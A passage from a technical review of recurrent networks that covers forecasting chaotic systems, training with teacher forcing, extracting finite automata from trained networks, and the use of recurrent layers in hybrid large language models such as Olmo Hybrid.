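To make the task as easy as they could for ordinary reservoirs, Zhang and Cornelius tuned the settings for a single trajectory, trained 100 reservoirs of 300 neurons on it, and tested whether they could reproduce it. Before it can forecast, a reservoir needs some true values as input so that its hidden state reflects the recent past. In the main example, forecasts failed unless this warm-up lasted about 6 time units, or 300 values, and doubling the number of neurons didn't help. By the end of that warm-up, the bob had almost too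 little energy left to escape from its magnet, so the outcome was nearly settled.

They then tried next-generation reservoirs, which need only a few values to start because they have no random network. The update is

x_(t+1) = x_t + W g_t

The vector g_t contains a constant, the last few states, and whatever nonlinear functions of those states the designer chooses. Ridge regression again finds W. The results depended almost entirely on the chosen functions:

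- With polynomials, most forecasts ran off to infinity or were right only near the magnets. Going up to the fifth degree already took 6,188 features.
- With 1,000 functions shaped like the magnetic force but centred on random points, 53.4 per cent of forecasts ended at the right magnet. Guessing would give 33.3 per cent.
- With the exact force terms, 98.6 per cent were right. Training on a single trajectory, which visits only one basin, still gave 85 per cent.
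- With the exact terms but magnet positions that were wrong by up to 0.01, accuracy fell below 50 per cent. The magnets are 1 unit apart.

The poor models fitted the training data closely. With the 1,000 force-shaped functions, the typical one-step error was 0.0005, yet models often predicted the wrong magnet even from starting points in the training set. Since ridge regression gives the best weights for the chosen features, a better optimiser of the same objective couldn't have helped. Next-generation reservoirs are universal approximators, but Zhang and Cornelius consider this a weak guarantee, because a close fit to each step doesn't ensure that the model behaves well when it runs by itself.

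The same thing happened with a ring of nine coupled oscillators. Polynomial and general trigonometric features did about as well as guessing, while using the exact terms gave the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time.

*How more data can hurt* (2024) links larger training sets to instability in next-generation reservoirs. One reason to expect this is that R Rᵀ in the ridge formula grows with the number of examples, so a fixed penalty λ has less and less effect.

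### Why gradients explode on chaotic data

Training all the weights lets the network develop its own features, but it requires gradient descent, which reservoir computing avoids. In *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021) proved that when a recurrent network's dynamics are chaotic, as they must be to reproduce a chaotic system, its gradients diverge whatever its architecture.

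The proof compares two uses of the same product of Jacobians. One is the largest Lyapunov exponent Λ, which measures how fast tiny differences between two states grow:

Λ = lim (1/T) log ‖J_T J_(T−1) … J_2‖ as T → ∞

A positive Λ means that the product of Jacobians grows roughly like e^(ΛT). Backpropagation multiplies the same Jacobians. A network that has learned a chaotic system must be chaotic itself, so its Λ is positive and its gradients explode. For the Lorenz equations, Λ is about 0.9 per time unit, so the product grows by a factor of roughly 75 million over 20 time units.

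The theorem covers simple recurrent networks, LSTMs, GRUs and piecewise-linear networks, for almost every starting state that leads to the chaotic attractor. Mikhaeil and colleagues also prove that gradients stay bounded when a network settles to a fixed point or a repeating cycle. Designs that force all networks to settle this way avoid exploding gradients, but they can't represent chaos. Bengio and colleagues had found that errors shrink and gradients vanish in networks that store a bit robustly.

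Since the architecture can't solve the problem, Mikhaeil and colleagues changed the training. They used sparse teacher forcing, which replaces the hidden state every τ steps with one calculated from the true data. This returns the network to the true trajectory and cuts the chain of Jacobians. They suggest τ = ln 2/Λ, the time in which a small error doubles. If τ is too short, the network never has to learn slower patterns, and if it is too long, the gradients explode.

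In their experiments on the Lorenz equations, a driven oscillator and temperature records from Jena, Germany, the best interval was close to this value for a tanh network, an LSTM and a piecewise-linear network. Gradient clipping did much worse, even with the LSTM. Cutting the series into short windows also failed when each window started from zero or from the network's own last state, so correcting the state matters as much as shortening the chain.

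Hess, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics*, corrected the state a little at every step instead. If z is the network's state and z̄ the state calculated from the data, the next update starts from

(1 − α)z + αz̄

The factor α lies between 0 and 1. Because only a share 1 − α of the state comes from the network, every Jacobian is multiplied by 1 − α. If no Jacobian stretches a vector by more than a factor of σ, then setting α = 1 − 1/σ (0.2 for σ = 1.25) keeps the product from exploding over any length of time. The gradients may still vanish. Hess and colleagues found this value of α too cautious in practice, so they start with α = 1 and lower it during training to a limit they estimate from the data.

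The forcing stops when training ends. As with the reservoirs, the network therefore trains on corrected states and then has to run without correction.

### A good forecast with the wrong long-run behaviour

A forecast is accurate in the short run if it stays close to the true path, which no forecast of a chaotic system can do for long. A model can still have the right long-run behaviour, meaning that it visits each part of the state space as often as the true system does and oscillates at the same frequencies. A model can succeed in either way without the other. One that predicts 20 steps well and then settles to a constant value has the wrong long-run behaviour, and one that follows the right attractor from the wrong starting point gives useless forecasts.

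Hess and colleagues measured forecast error and long-run mismatch on recordings of a human heart (ECG) and brain (EEG). The forecast error is the mean squared error 20 steps ahead, and the long-run mismatch compares how often the model and the data visit each part of the state space. Lower is better for both. The table gives medians over 20 training runs.

| Method | ECG forecast error | ECG long-run mismatch | EEG forecast error | EEG long-run mismatch |
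|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise-linear network, generalised forcing | 0.0024 | 4.3 | 0.55 | 2.1 |
| Same network, sparse forcing | 0.005 | 7.1 | 0.25 | 14 |
| Reservoir | 0.004 | 5.3 | 0.59 | 14 |
| LSTM | 0.025 | 15.2 | 0.92 | 30 |

On the EEG data, the network trained with sparse forcing had less than half the forecast error of the one trained with generalised forcing, but its long-run mismatch with the data was nearly seven times as large. The reservoir forecast almost as well as the network with generalised forcing, but its long-run behaviour was also far worse. Anyone interested in the system's dynamics would therefore have chosen the wrong model by comparing forecast errors alone.

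These results don't show that generalised forcing is always better. Hess and colleagues tuned α but used the formula to set the interval for sparse forcing. They also couldn't get the same improvement with a tanh network or an earlier piecewise-linear design. Almost all recent methods do well on simulated systems such as the Lorenz equations, so the differences appear mainly on real recordings.

### Regions absent from training

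A single long trajectory is enough to learn the long-run behaviour of a system with one attractor, because the trajectory eventually covers that attractor. Many systems have several attractors, each with its own basin, and data from one basin may contain no information about the others.

Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) proved in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* that flexible models can't reliably learn the dynamics in basins of attraction that the training data doesn't cover. Under a mild condition, infinitely many smooth systems match the true one perfectly in the training basins and are wrong by at least some fixed amount elsewhere. The equations in an unseen basin can change without affecting any training trajectory, so the change doesn't affect any loss calculated from those trajectories.

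Knowing the form of the equations removes most of the ambiguity. Göring and colleagues prove that if the equations are weighted sums of known functions, one trajectory normally determines all the weights and therefore every basin. The exceptions are trajectories on which some of the functions can't be told apart. For instance, x² + y² equals 1 everywhere on the unit circle, so a trajectory on that circle can't distinguish the term x² + y² from the constant 1. The theorem explains how Zhang and Cornelius could predict all three basins of the pendulum from one trajectory when they supplied the exact forces.

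Göring and colleagues trained three leading kinds of model on the Duffing oscillator, which has two basins in the setting they used. They trained each kind 50 times on four trajectories from one basin, and all three kinds failed in the other basin. More data from the same basin made no difference. The same architectures learned the whole system when trained on data from both basins, so they could represent it.

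Starting from a correct solution didn't help either. Göring and colleagues took 20 recurrent networks that had learned both basins and trained them further on only one. The error in the other basin rose about 20-fold, while the error in the training basin hardly changed. Howe's linear networks also left exact solutions during training, but doing so lowered their loss. In Göring's networks, removing the data from one basin let the weights change in more directions without raising the loss.

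The starting weights also favour simple systems. Every random network that Göring and colleagues sampled at the usual small weight scale had only one stable state. Larger weights produced more complex behaviour, but those networks were almost impossible to train.

### Pretrained models

Since 2025, researchers have tried to supply the missing knowledge by training one model on many dynamical systems. Given a short stretch of a new series, the model continues it without further training. *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (2025) reports that existing pretrained forecasting models generally fail to reproduce long-run behaviour, and develops a model to do so, trained with sparse teacher forcing. According to its related-work section, proper training matters more than the choice of architecture, which is consistent with the results on the heart and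 brain recordings.

General forecasting models may make good short-term predictions by a much simpler method. *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites evidence that Chronos, one such model, can rely on "context parroting", which means finding an earlier passage that resembles the latest values and copying what came next. This works until the two passages diverge. A model that keeps copying the same passage eventually repeats itself, which a chaotic system never does.

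Pretraining doesn't remove the limit that Göring and colleagues proved. Data from one basin still don't determine the system's behavior in the others, so a pretrained model can get that behavior right only if the new system is similar enough to the ones it was trained on.

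## What is found inside trained recurrent networks

A network that passes every test may have learned the target automaton, or something else that gives the same answers on the test strings. Testing longer strings can expose a difference but can't rule one out. Researchers have therefore examined trained networks' hidden states to try to work out which automaton, if any, each one implements. A program can check whether two finite automata agree on strings of every length, so if the extracted automaton matches the network faithfully, comparing it with the target would show whether the network learned the target.

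### Queries and counterexamples

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* builds an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a string belongs to the language. An equivalence query proposes an automaton, and the answer is either "correct" or a string on which the automaton is wrong.

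The trained network answers membership queries directly. With a parity network, L* proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with one state, for the empty string, which the network rejects.
2. It tries 0 and 1. The network rejects 0, so 0 can share the first state. It accepts 1, which needs a second state.
3. It tries 10 and 11. The network accepts 10, like 1, and rejects 11, like the empty string. Every transition now leads to an existing state, so L* proposes the two-state parity automaton.

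Equivalence queries are harder, and Weiss and colleagues answer them only approximately. Their program builds a second automaton by dividing the hidden states into blocks, starting with a single block. It explores this automaton and the proposed one in parallel, following the transitions of one hidden state per block. When one block corresponds to two different states of the proposed automaton, the program picks a continuation that separates them and runs the network on it. If the network's output differs from the proposed automaton's, the program gives L* the string as a counterexample. Otherwise the block was too coarse, and the program splits it. The process ends when the two automata agree or time runs out.

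Every counterexample is a string on which the network differs from the proposed automaton. But a finding of agreement does not guarantee that the two match, as Weiss and colleagues point out. In the parity network from the first section, for example, the stored 0 or 1 drifts by 0.001 at each step. The program needs only two blocks, divided near one half, and then follows the two transitions from 0 and the two from 0.999. All four lead to the right block, so the program returns a perfect parity automaton for a network that fails after 500 symbols.

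In 36 of 54 experiments on random automata, the method recovered exactly the language on which the network had trained. It also found errors in networks with perfect scores. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the method found within seconds that it accepted "25.net". A GRU trained on balanced brackets made no mistakes on about 44,600 training strings but accepted an unbalanced one, and random sampling found neither this error nor the LSTM's.

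The method works poorly when a network has no compact automaton to find. For the email network, the last automaton the method proposed had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings.

### Merging states

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, avoid equivalence queries and work from a fixed set of strings:

1. Run the network on the strings and record its hidden state and its answer after every symbol.
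2. Build a tree with one state for every prefix. This automaton reproduces the recorded answers but has no loops, so it can't accept any string outside the set.
3. Merge two states if the network gives both the same answer and their hidden vectors point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine above 0.99. The merged state keeps the transitions of both, which creates loops.
4. Reduce the result to the smallest equivalent automaton with a standard algorithm.

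The Tomita languages are a benchmark of seven small regular languages. With 300 strings of length 10, the method recovered the correct automaton for six of them in all five runs, and for the seventh in three of the five runs.

The cosine threshold for merging states affects whether the automaton is correct. For the language of repeated ab's, lowering it to 0.5 merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string. A very strict threshold gave a correct automaton with many redundant states, which the last step removed.

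Merrill and Tsilivis prove that a threshold is safe if the tanh neurons are close enough to their limits of −1 and 1. Scale the hidden vectors to length 1, and suppose each is within ε of the vector it would become if all d neurons reached their limits. Two vectors with a cosine above 1 − κ then represent the same state if

√κ < √2 (1/√d − ε)

For their 100 neurons and κ = 0.01, ε must be below about 0.03. They did not set the threshold with this formula, so the proof explains why the method can work but does not certify the automata that the method returned.

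### Decoding groups of states

Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, started with the smallest automaton for each of about 500 regular languages. For each language, they trained a network on 1,000 strings, then trained a classifier to predict the automaton's current state from the network's hidden state.

The classifiers often confused individual states, especially in larger automata, and nonlinear classifiers did no better than linear ones. Merging a few of the automaton's states into groups raised accuracy to 90 per cent. In a language of simple email addresses, for example, one group contained two states that both read a run of letters, but at different places in the address.

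If the network also merged two states, giving both the same hidden state, it would make errors, because any two states of a minimal automaton give different answers after some continuation. It could still score well if the test strings rarely included that continuation. The decoding results don't prove that the network merged states, because it may keep them apart in a way that the classifiers could not detect. Having fewer groups also makes prediction easier, although merging random states helped less.

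Merrill and Tsilivis trained their networks on far more data, 100,000 strings with a label after every symbol, and the Tomita automata are small. Either difference could explain why they were able to extract complete automata.

### How an automaton forms during training

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, extracted an automaton after every pass through the training data. They trained a network of 100 rectified linear neurons on parity, using all strings of up to ten symbols. Two strings counted as the same state if the distance between their hidden vectors was below a small cutoff.

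The network started with small random weights and only a few distinct states. The number of states grew until the automaton was a complete tree of the training strings, which amounts to memorising the answers. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Once enough had merged for the automaton to become finite, the error on longer strings fell at every length simultaneously. The network stayed correct on strings of up to 10,000 symbols. Its automaton still had many more states than necessary, but the standard reduction turned it into the two-state parity automaton.

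Gradient descent can lower the loss by pulling two hidden vectors together, even though the loss has no term that directly favors merging. Suppose two strings have the same correct answer and the network gets only one of them right. Because the readout is continuous, moving the hidden vector for the wrongly answered string towards the other vector also moves its answer towards the correct one.

van Rossem and Saxe model this with two hidden vectors that training can move freely and answers that depend on them approximately linearly. The vectors end up at the same point under two conditions. The two strings must have the same correct answer after every continuation in the training data, and the following must hold:

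C < N G^(n−m)

N is the number of those continuations, n is the length of the shortest one, and m is the length of the shorter string. The untrained network multiplies distances by G, which is below 1, at each step, and C is an unknown constant. The shortest continuation is the empty one, so n is 0. With G = 0.1, the factor G^(n−m) is 100 for strings of two symbols and 100 million for strings of eight. Merging should therefore require long enough strings, small enough starting weights and enough data.

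The experiments matched the theory. Merging began only above a certain string length, and all 103,460 pairs that merged had the same correct answers after every possible continuation. When the experimenters varied the starting weights and the amount of data, every network fitted its training set, but accuracy on strings of 100 symbols jumped from 50 to 100 per cent at a sharp boundary. The theory can't predict where that boundary lies because C is unknown. It also leaves out noise and any interaction among more than two strings. Still, the same pattern appeared with tanh neurons and with random automata of up to seven states.

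A network can keep merging states after its accuracy has stopped improving. Merrill and Tsilivis compared a network after 2 and after 20 passes through the data. The network made no errors on held-out strings at either point, but they needed far fewer strings to extract a correct automaton from the later version.

### Variation between seeds

An extracted automaton describes a single training run, and another seed may give a different automaton. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using 30 seeds for each of 96 designs. One task was to remember the last nonzero value, +1 or −1, on each of three inputs, which requires an automaton with eight states.

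The typical network stored the eight combinations as eight stable hidden states, with unstable states between them that directed the network from one to another. This layout was much the same for simple networks, GRUs and LSTMs, but the geometry of the hidden vectors varied with the type of network. On another task, a trained and an untrained network could be more alike, by a standard measure of similarity, than two trained networks with different nonlinear functions. The comparison of layouts excluded the fewer than 10 per cent of networks that had an unusual number of fixed points, so it understates the variation.

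Networks that do equally well in training can differ on longer sequences. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), an early attempt to classify these networks, sorts the solutions to each task into a few types and links them to different patterns of extrapolation. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured the variation among 3,400 networks. They stopped training at a fixed loss for each task, then tested the networks with the length of the trial, or of the delay within it, doubled. Networks trained on more complex tasks had more similar dynamics but more different weights. Using larger networks or adding regularisation reduced the variation in weights, dynamics and errors on the longer trials.

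Trained networks may reach similar solutions more because training favors them than because the task requires them. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a linear network that has to reproduce a number after a delay. Many different sets of weights can do this. Under certain assumptions, gradient descent from small weights finds a solution that holds the number as slowly fading activity along a single direction of the state space. Other solutions pass the number through a chain of directions, which takes less activity but makes the network more sensitive to noise.

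*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to push training towards less common solutions by penalising activity that resembles that of earlier networks. The resulting networks stored information in changing patterns of activity instead of at fixed points, and sometimes performed better under unfamiliar conditions. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that ordinary training can also produce different mechanisms, even with the same task and loss.

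### Kolen's objection

Kolen (1993), in *Fool's Gold*, argued that extraction can produce an automaton that isn't in the network, because a continuous system may be sensitive to its starting state and the observer sees it only through discrete measurements.

One simple system doubles a number between 0 and 1 at every step and drops the whole part. An observer splits the range into two blocks at one half and follows one number from each for a single step. Since 0.1 goes to 0.2 and 0.9 goes to 0.8, both stay in their blocks, and the extracted automaton has two states that each lead only back to themselves. But 0.1 goes on from 0.2 to 0.4 and then 0.8, so it changes blocks on the third step. Smaller blocks only postpone the problem, because doubling eventually separates any two nearby numbers. The choice of blocks also affects the result, as the threshold did for repeated ab's.

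One reply is to define states by behaviour instead of position. Tino, Horne and colleagues, in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat two hidden states as equivalent if the network would give the same answers from either one for every future input. They show that if a network exactly imitates a minimal automaton, the groups of equivalent hidden states it can reach correspond one to one with the automaton's states, so the observer does not have to choose how to group the hidden states. They also report Mike Casey's proof that a fine enough grid always separates these groups in a network that performs the task despite noise.

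These results assume that the network implements an automaton, so they answer Kolen's objection only for such networks. The method of Weiss and colleagues assumes less, because it adds a state only when the network's outputs require it, but it can stop too early.

Some networks learn a language that no finite automaton can recognise. Wiles, Blair and Bodén's *Representation Beyond Finite States* describes networks that learn to predict such languages, and the LSTM counters in the section on Turing machines are a similar case. An automaton extracted from such a network can describe it only up to some limit. This may be why successive counterexamples from the bracket network each raised the nesting depth of the proposed automaton by one.

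### Certifying untested lengths

Extraction can prove that a network is wrong by producing a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it, but it is harder to prove that the network is right for inputs of every length.

If a network is known to be an automaton with K states and the target has m, testing every string of up to K + m − 2 symbols is enough to tell whether they match, because automata of these sizes that disagree on any string must disagree on one of those. Checking a four-state network against the two-state parity automaton takes 31 strings, including the empty one. Van Rossem and Saxe state that training strings as long as the number of states in the target are enough to guarantee a match, but the required length also depends on the size of the learned automaton. For example, an automaton that tracks parity for ten symbols and then always answers "even"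 agrees with parity on every string in their training set.

K is hard to determine. Finite precision gives only an astronomically large upper bound. Extraction gives a small K only by treating nearby hidden states as identical, and small differences between them may grow on longer strings. Tino and colleagues discuss networks that work on short strings but fail on long ones because the regions representing the states gradually break down. One can still extract a correct automaton from such a network, and the automaton outperforms the network. Howe's linear networks similarly contained correct transitions that an additive term hid.

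Proving that a network is correct on inputs of every length requires checking whole regions of hidden states, not just sampled ones. Each automaton state needs a region where the readout always gives the right answer, and each input symbol must move every point in that region into the region for the correct next state. If the network starts in the region for the automaton's start state, it is correct at every length by induction.

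The tanh neuron that stores one bit passes this test when it receives no input. Its update, tanh(2x), moves every number between 0.8 and 1 to between 0.92 and 0.97, within the same range. The drifting parity network fails for any choice of regions, because repeated 0s eventually push the stored number across the dividing line. Omlin and Giles proved that the states stay separated in networks they had built by hand. The extraction experiments on trained networks tracked states only on sampled strings, so they don't guarantee this.

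## Recurrent layers in large language models

Most of the networks in the earlier sections were small and learned a single task. A language model learns to predict text, and following an automaton is at most a small part of that, so a layer that can track permutations won't necessarily improve its predictions.

### Current hybrid models

Most large language models are transformers, whose attention layers give each token access to information from every earlier one. An attention layer stores a record of each token, so its memory grows with the text, whereas a linear recurrent layer has a state of fixed size. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, calculate that at 32,000 tokens a standard attention layer stores about 512 megabytes, while one of their recurrent layers stores about 1 megabyte. But a fixed state can't hold everything in a long text, so many designers now combine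 the two kinds of layer.

By April 2026, several families of open models combined recurrent layers with attention layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 and Moonshot's Kimi Linear use variants of Gated DeltaNet, which is DeltaNet with an extra factor that shrinks the whole state at each step. Kimi Linear has three recurrent layers for every attention layer, as does Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Nvidia's Nemotron-H and IBM's Granite 4 combine attention with Mamba-2 instead. In Nemotron-H, 8 per cent of the layers use attention.

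### Why designers choose parallel updates

Nonlinear recurrent layers track states more reliably in small tests, but they are slow to train because they process each sequence one token at a time. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, measured the speed of a 7-billion-parameter model with a tanh update in all its recurrent layers and no attention. On eight GPUs it processed 13.8 billion tokens a day in sequences of 1,024 tokens, but only 4.6 billion in sequences of 16,384. Some newer methods estimate all the hidden states at once and then correct the estimates together. These methods need a lot of memory unless each neuron's update is independent of the other neurons, which removes much of the expressivity.

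Extra expressivity can slow linear layers too. Carzaniga and colleagues report that the predecessor of their network, which builds something like a transition table for each token, ran more than 40 times slower than Mamba-2 with the same number of parameters. The new network instead picks from a fixed set of tables and trains within 6 per cent of DeltaNet's speed at up to 3 billion parameters. On a state-tracking task written in English, replacing Mamba-2 with the new network in hybrid models raised accuracy on longer texts by up to 10 per cent.

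Computational requirements don't explain every design choice, however. Allowing negative eigenvalues in DeltaNet takes no extra computation, and Olmo Hybrid allows them, but Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear do not.

### Effects on text, code and mathematics

Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet models with 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with and without negative eigenvalues. At both sizes, negative eigenvalues lowered perplexity (meaning better next-token prediction) on code and mathematics, where Grazzi and colleagues had expected state tracking to help, though they show these gains only as plotted curves. On held-out web text, perplexity was slightly worse with negative eigenvalues throughout training. The larger model's average accuracy on standard benchmarks was also lower with them, at 52.4 per cent compared with 53.1 per cent without.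 Allowing negative eigenvalues in a Mamba model made perplexity worse even on code and mathematics.

Carzaniga and colleagues cite the more expressive DeltaProduct of Siems and colleagues as evidence that better state tracking lowers perplexity on code and mathematics. But *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the gains in language-model evaluations from both negative eigenvalues and DeltaProduct as modest. Each extra reflection per token also adds computation, so a DeltaProduct model takes more compute to train than a DeltaNet with the same parameters and data.

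Mishra and colleagues went further and made the update nonlinear. Their state is a matrix H, which changes by the rule

H_t = f_t H_(t-1) + (1 − f_t) tanh(H_(t-1) W + k_t v_tᵀ)

The gate f_t and the vectors k_t and v_t depend only on the input, so the network can compute them for all tokens at once. Only the update of H is sequential. Models with 410 million and 7 billion parameters were trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The larger size uses 1.1 billion parameters per token. The hybrids had one attention layer for every seven recurrent ones. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

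| Recurrent layers | 410 million | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None (transformer) | 23.32 | 14.94 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 21.89 | 13.51 |
| Mamba-2 | 21.59 | 13.10 |
| M²RNN | 21.53 | 13.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet, with one layer of M²RNN | 21.39 | 13.07 |

The nonlinear layers beat Gated DeltaNet by 0.4 to 0.5 points but Mamba-2 by at most 0.1, even though Mamba-2's diagonal matrices make it the weakest of the three at state tracking. The ranking of the layers therefore doesn't match their order of expressivity. The last row is the most useful to a designer because a single nonlinear layer gave most or all of the improvement over Gated DeltaNet and slowed training by less than 6 per cent.

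A further experiment suggests that much depends on memory and ease of training. A plain tanh network of about 410 million parameters had a perplexity of 33.5. Adding the gate, which helps keep gradients from vanishing over many steps, reduced this to 27.0. Enlarging the state from 1,360 numbers to 86,016 without the gate reduced it to 26.4, and making both changes reduced it to 23.0. All four networks were nonlinear, so nonlinearity cannot account for the ten-point improvement. State size can't explain every difference in performance either, because the M²RNN hybrid beat the Gated DeltaNet hybrid even though its state was one third the size.

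### The Olmo comparison

In Olmo 3, Ai2's earlier 7-billion-parameter transformer, three quarters of the attention layers cover only a limited window of recent tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces these layers with Gated DeltaNet. Merrill and colleagues report that the hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer training tokens, and its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with 49 per cent fewer.

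The gains weren't concentrated where state tracking should matter most. After the main stage of training, on about 6 trillion tokens, the hybrid scored 27.0 on mathematics against Olmo 3's 23.3, but 17.1 on code against 19.6. A second stage on selected data put it slightly ahead on both. It also did better on long texts, scoring 85.0 against 70.9 on a test with 64,000 tokens. Part of that gap came from a different way of handling positions, and with Olmo 3's method the hybrid scored 76.9.

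To estimate how the advantage changes with size, Merrill and colleagues trained smaller models, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and fitted the loss L with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals did not overlap. Because the exponent on D is so small, the transformer would need about 1.8 times as much data to offset this 12 per cent difference. The differences in E and A were inconclusive.

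Predictions for larger models are less certain. The fit with free exponents implies that a hybrid with 70 billion parameters would need 1.9 times fewer tokens than a transformer. But at 10^22 arithmetic operations, it predicts a loss of 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.14 to +0.06, which includes zero.

The comparisons differ in what they hold equal:

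| Comparison | Parameters | Data | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative eigenvalues, Grazzi and colleagues | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Nonlinear hybrids, Mishra and colleagues | About equal | Equal | More for nonlinear layers |
| Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 | 7.0 and 6.8 billion | Similar | Similar training speed |
| Smaller models, Merrill and colleagues | Differ, but the fit allows for this | Equal | Compared through the fit |

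Comparisons between other released models provide much less evidence about architecture. Nemotron-H, for instance, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 2.5 times as many as Olmo Hybrid.

### Does expressivity explain the gain?

Merrill and colleagues argue that a more expressive architecture can learn from less data. They treat language modelling as a huge number of separate skills, a few common and most rare, each of which a network learns after seeing enough examples. They assume that a skill takes fewer examples to learn if the architecture can express it, because a small part of the network can then carry it out exactly. Otherwise, the network has to approximate the skill with something like a large lookup table. Under these assumptions, a more expressive architecture has a lower B but the same exponents, which fits the measurements.

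In the version that fits best, the network eventually learns the inexpressible skills just as well, but needs more data. The theorems would then help predict how much data a skill takes, so they could guide design even when they rule out nothing at practical lengths. But this argument assumes a link between expressivity and data instead of deriving it from gradient descent. Merrill and colleagues present the argument only as a plausible explanation.

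Their own experiments also give a reason to doubt it. On short programs that swap five variables, a hybrid with negative eigenvalues was nearly perfect after 128 updates, while one without them scored 36 per cent, where guessing would give 20. On ordinary benchmarks the two hybrids were almost identical. At 1 billion parameters, the hybrid needed 0.669 bits per byte of text with negative eigenvalues and 0.667 without them, while the transformer needed 0.682 (lower is better). Negative eigenvalues therefore improved state tracking but contributed nothing measurable to the hybrid's advantage over the transformer.

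Merrill and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that Gated DeltaNet may be more expressive than transformers even without negative eigenvalues, or that it has some other benefit, such as more stable training. In their experiments, hybrids with Mamba-2 did worse than those with Gated DeltaNet, which fits the theory, but Mishra and colleagues found the reverse. On present evidence, adding recurrent layers helps, but it's unclear whether this is because they can track states.

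### Learning to track state from code

Negative eigenvalues can lower the loss only if the network learns from the training text how to use them. The usual group tests give the correct state after every symbol, but text reveals it only occasionally. Siems and colleagues therefore generated Python sessions in which commands rearrange the values of five variables and occasional print statements show part of the result. The models learned only by predicting the next token. If each print statement had shown all the values, the models could have ignored everything before the last one.

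The models had 280 million parameters and were trained on sessions of up to 64 commands, with at most eight commands between prints. DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned to track the values with all five random seeds, and it remained accurate on sessions of 128 commands with prints 16 commands apart. A transformer and DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues both failed. In the successful network, the tracking depended on one head, a part of a layer with its own state. Removing negative eigenvalues from that head sharply reduced accuracy, while removing them from any other head in the layer had no effect.

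Starting from a pretrained transformer didn't solve the problem. Siems and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 600 million parameters on similar sessions. When each command swapped only two values, accuracy fell as prints became rarer, from one after every command to one after every fourth. When a command could rearrange all five values, the model didn't learn the task.

These sessions are far simpler than real code, where a reader often can't tell what a step did. For example, a program might swap two values only if a random number is below one half. The network then has to store a probability for each possible state, and after a print statement, rule out some states and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Rescaling divides by a sum that depends on the network's current state, which a linear update can't do.

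Suppose two states each have probability 1/2. A random step moves half of each one's probability into a third state, and a print then rules out the third state. Both probabilities should return to 1/2, but a linear update without rescaling stores 1/4 and 1/4. The next round leaves 1/8 and 1/8, and after about 150 rounds both numbers become zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Doubling both numbers each round would fix this example, but in general the right factor depends on the probabilities. Siems and colleagues show that the problem occurs for two natural ways of storing the probabilities, but they don't prove that every linear network must fail or test the problem in training.

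### Writing out the steps

A transformer can also carry a state forward by writing it down. Each token a language model generates becomes part of its input, so a model that writes the running answer after every step has to work out only one step at a time. In modular-addition experiments by Ebrahimi and colleagues, transformers needed the least data when they wrote out the running sums. Training can still run in parallel, because the training text already contains the steps and the network can learn from all of them at once. The model has to work through the steps in order only when it generates its answer.

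Writing out intermediate steps takes time, and a suitable recurrent layer can make them unnecessary. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) proves this for a task that combines parity with recall. The model reads a string of bits and then a position, and must report whether the bit at that position differs from the parity of the whole string. With a fixed number of bits per activation, a hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can answer immediately if each bit appears twice in the prompt or the recurrent layer allows negative eigenvalues. A model with a fixed number of attention layers and no recurrence must first write a number of tokens that grows as some power of the string's length.

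Written reasoning can replace sequential steps inside the network, but a purely recurrent model also needs a large enough state. Because the question comes after the string, the state must already hold nearly one bit of information for every bit read. If it holds less, the model can't recover the missing information, however much it writes.

So far, recurrent layers have not given Olmo Hybrid an advantage in long written reasoning. After Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 were both trained on examples of such reasoning, the hybrid scored higher on MMLU (80.5 to 74.9) but lower on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition (66.2 to 69.6). Merrill and colleagues reused most of the data prepared for Olmo 3, and they think training data chosen for the hybrid might close the gap.

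Numerical error may also contribute. The hybrid's scores dropped sharply unless Merrill and colleagues turned off a standard software optimisation, and turning it off halved the model's speed at some lengths. Leaving it on but storing the recurrent state in 32-bit precision gave similar scores. They suspect that small rounding differences build up in the state from token to token, much as errors did in the linear networks trained on permutations.
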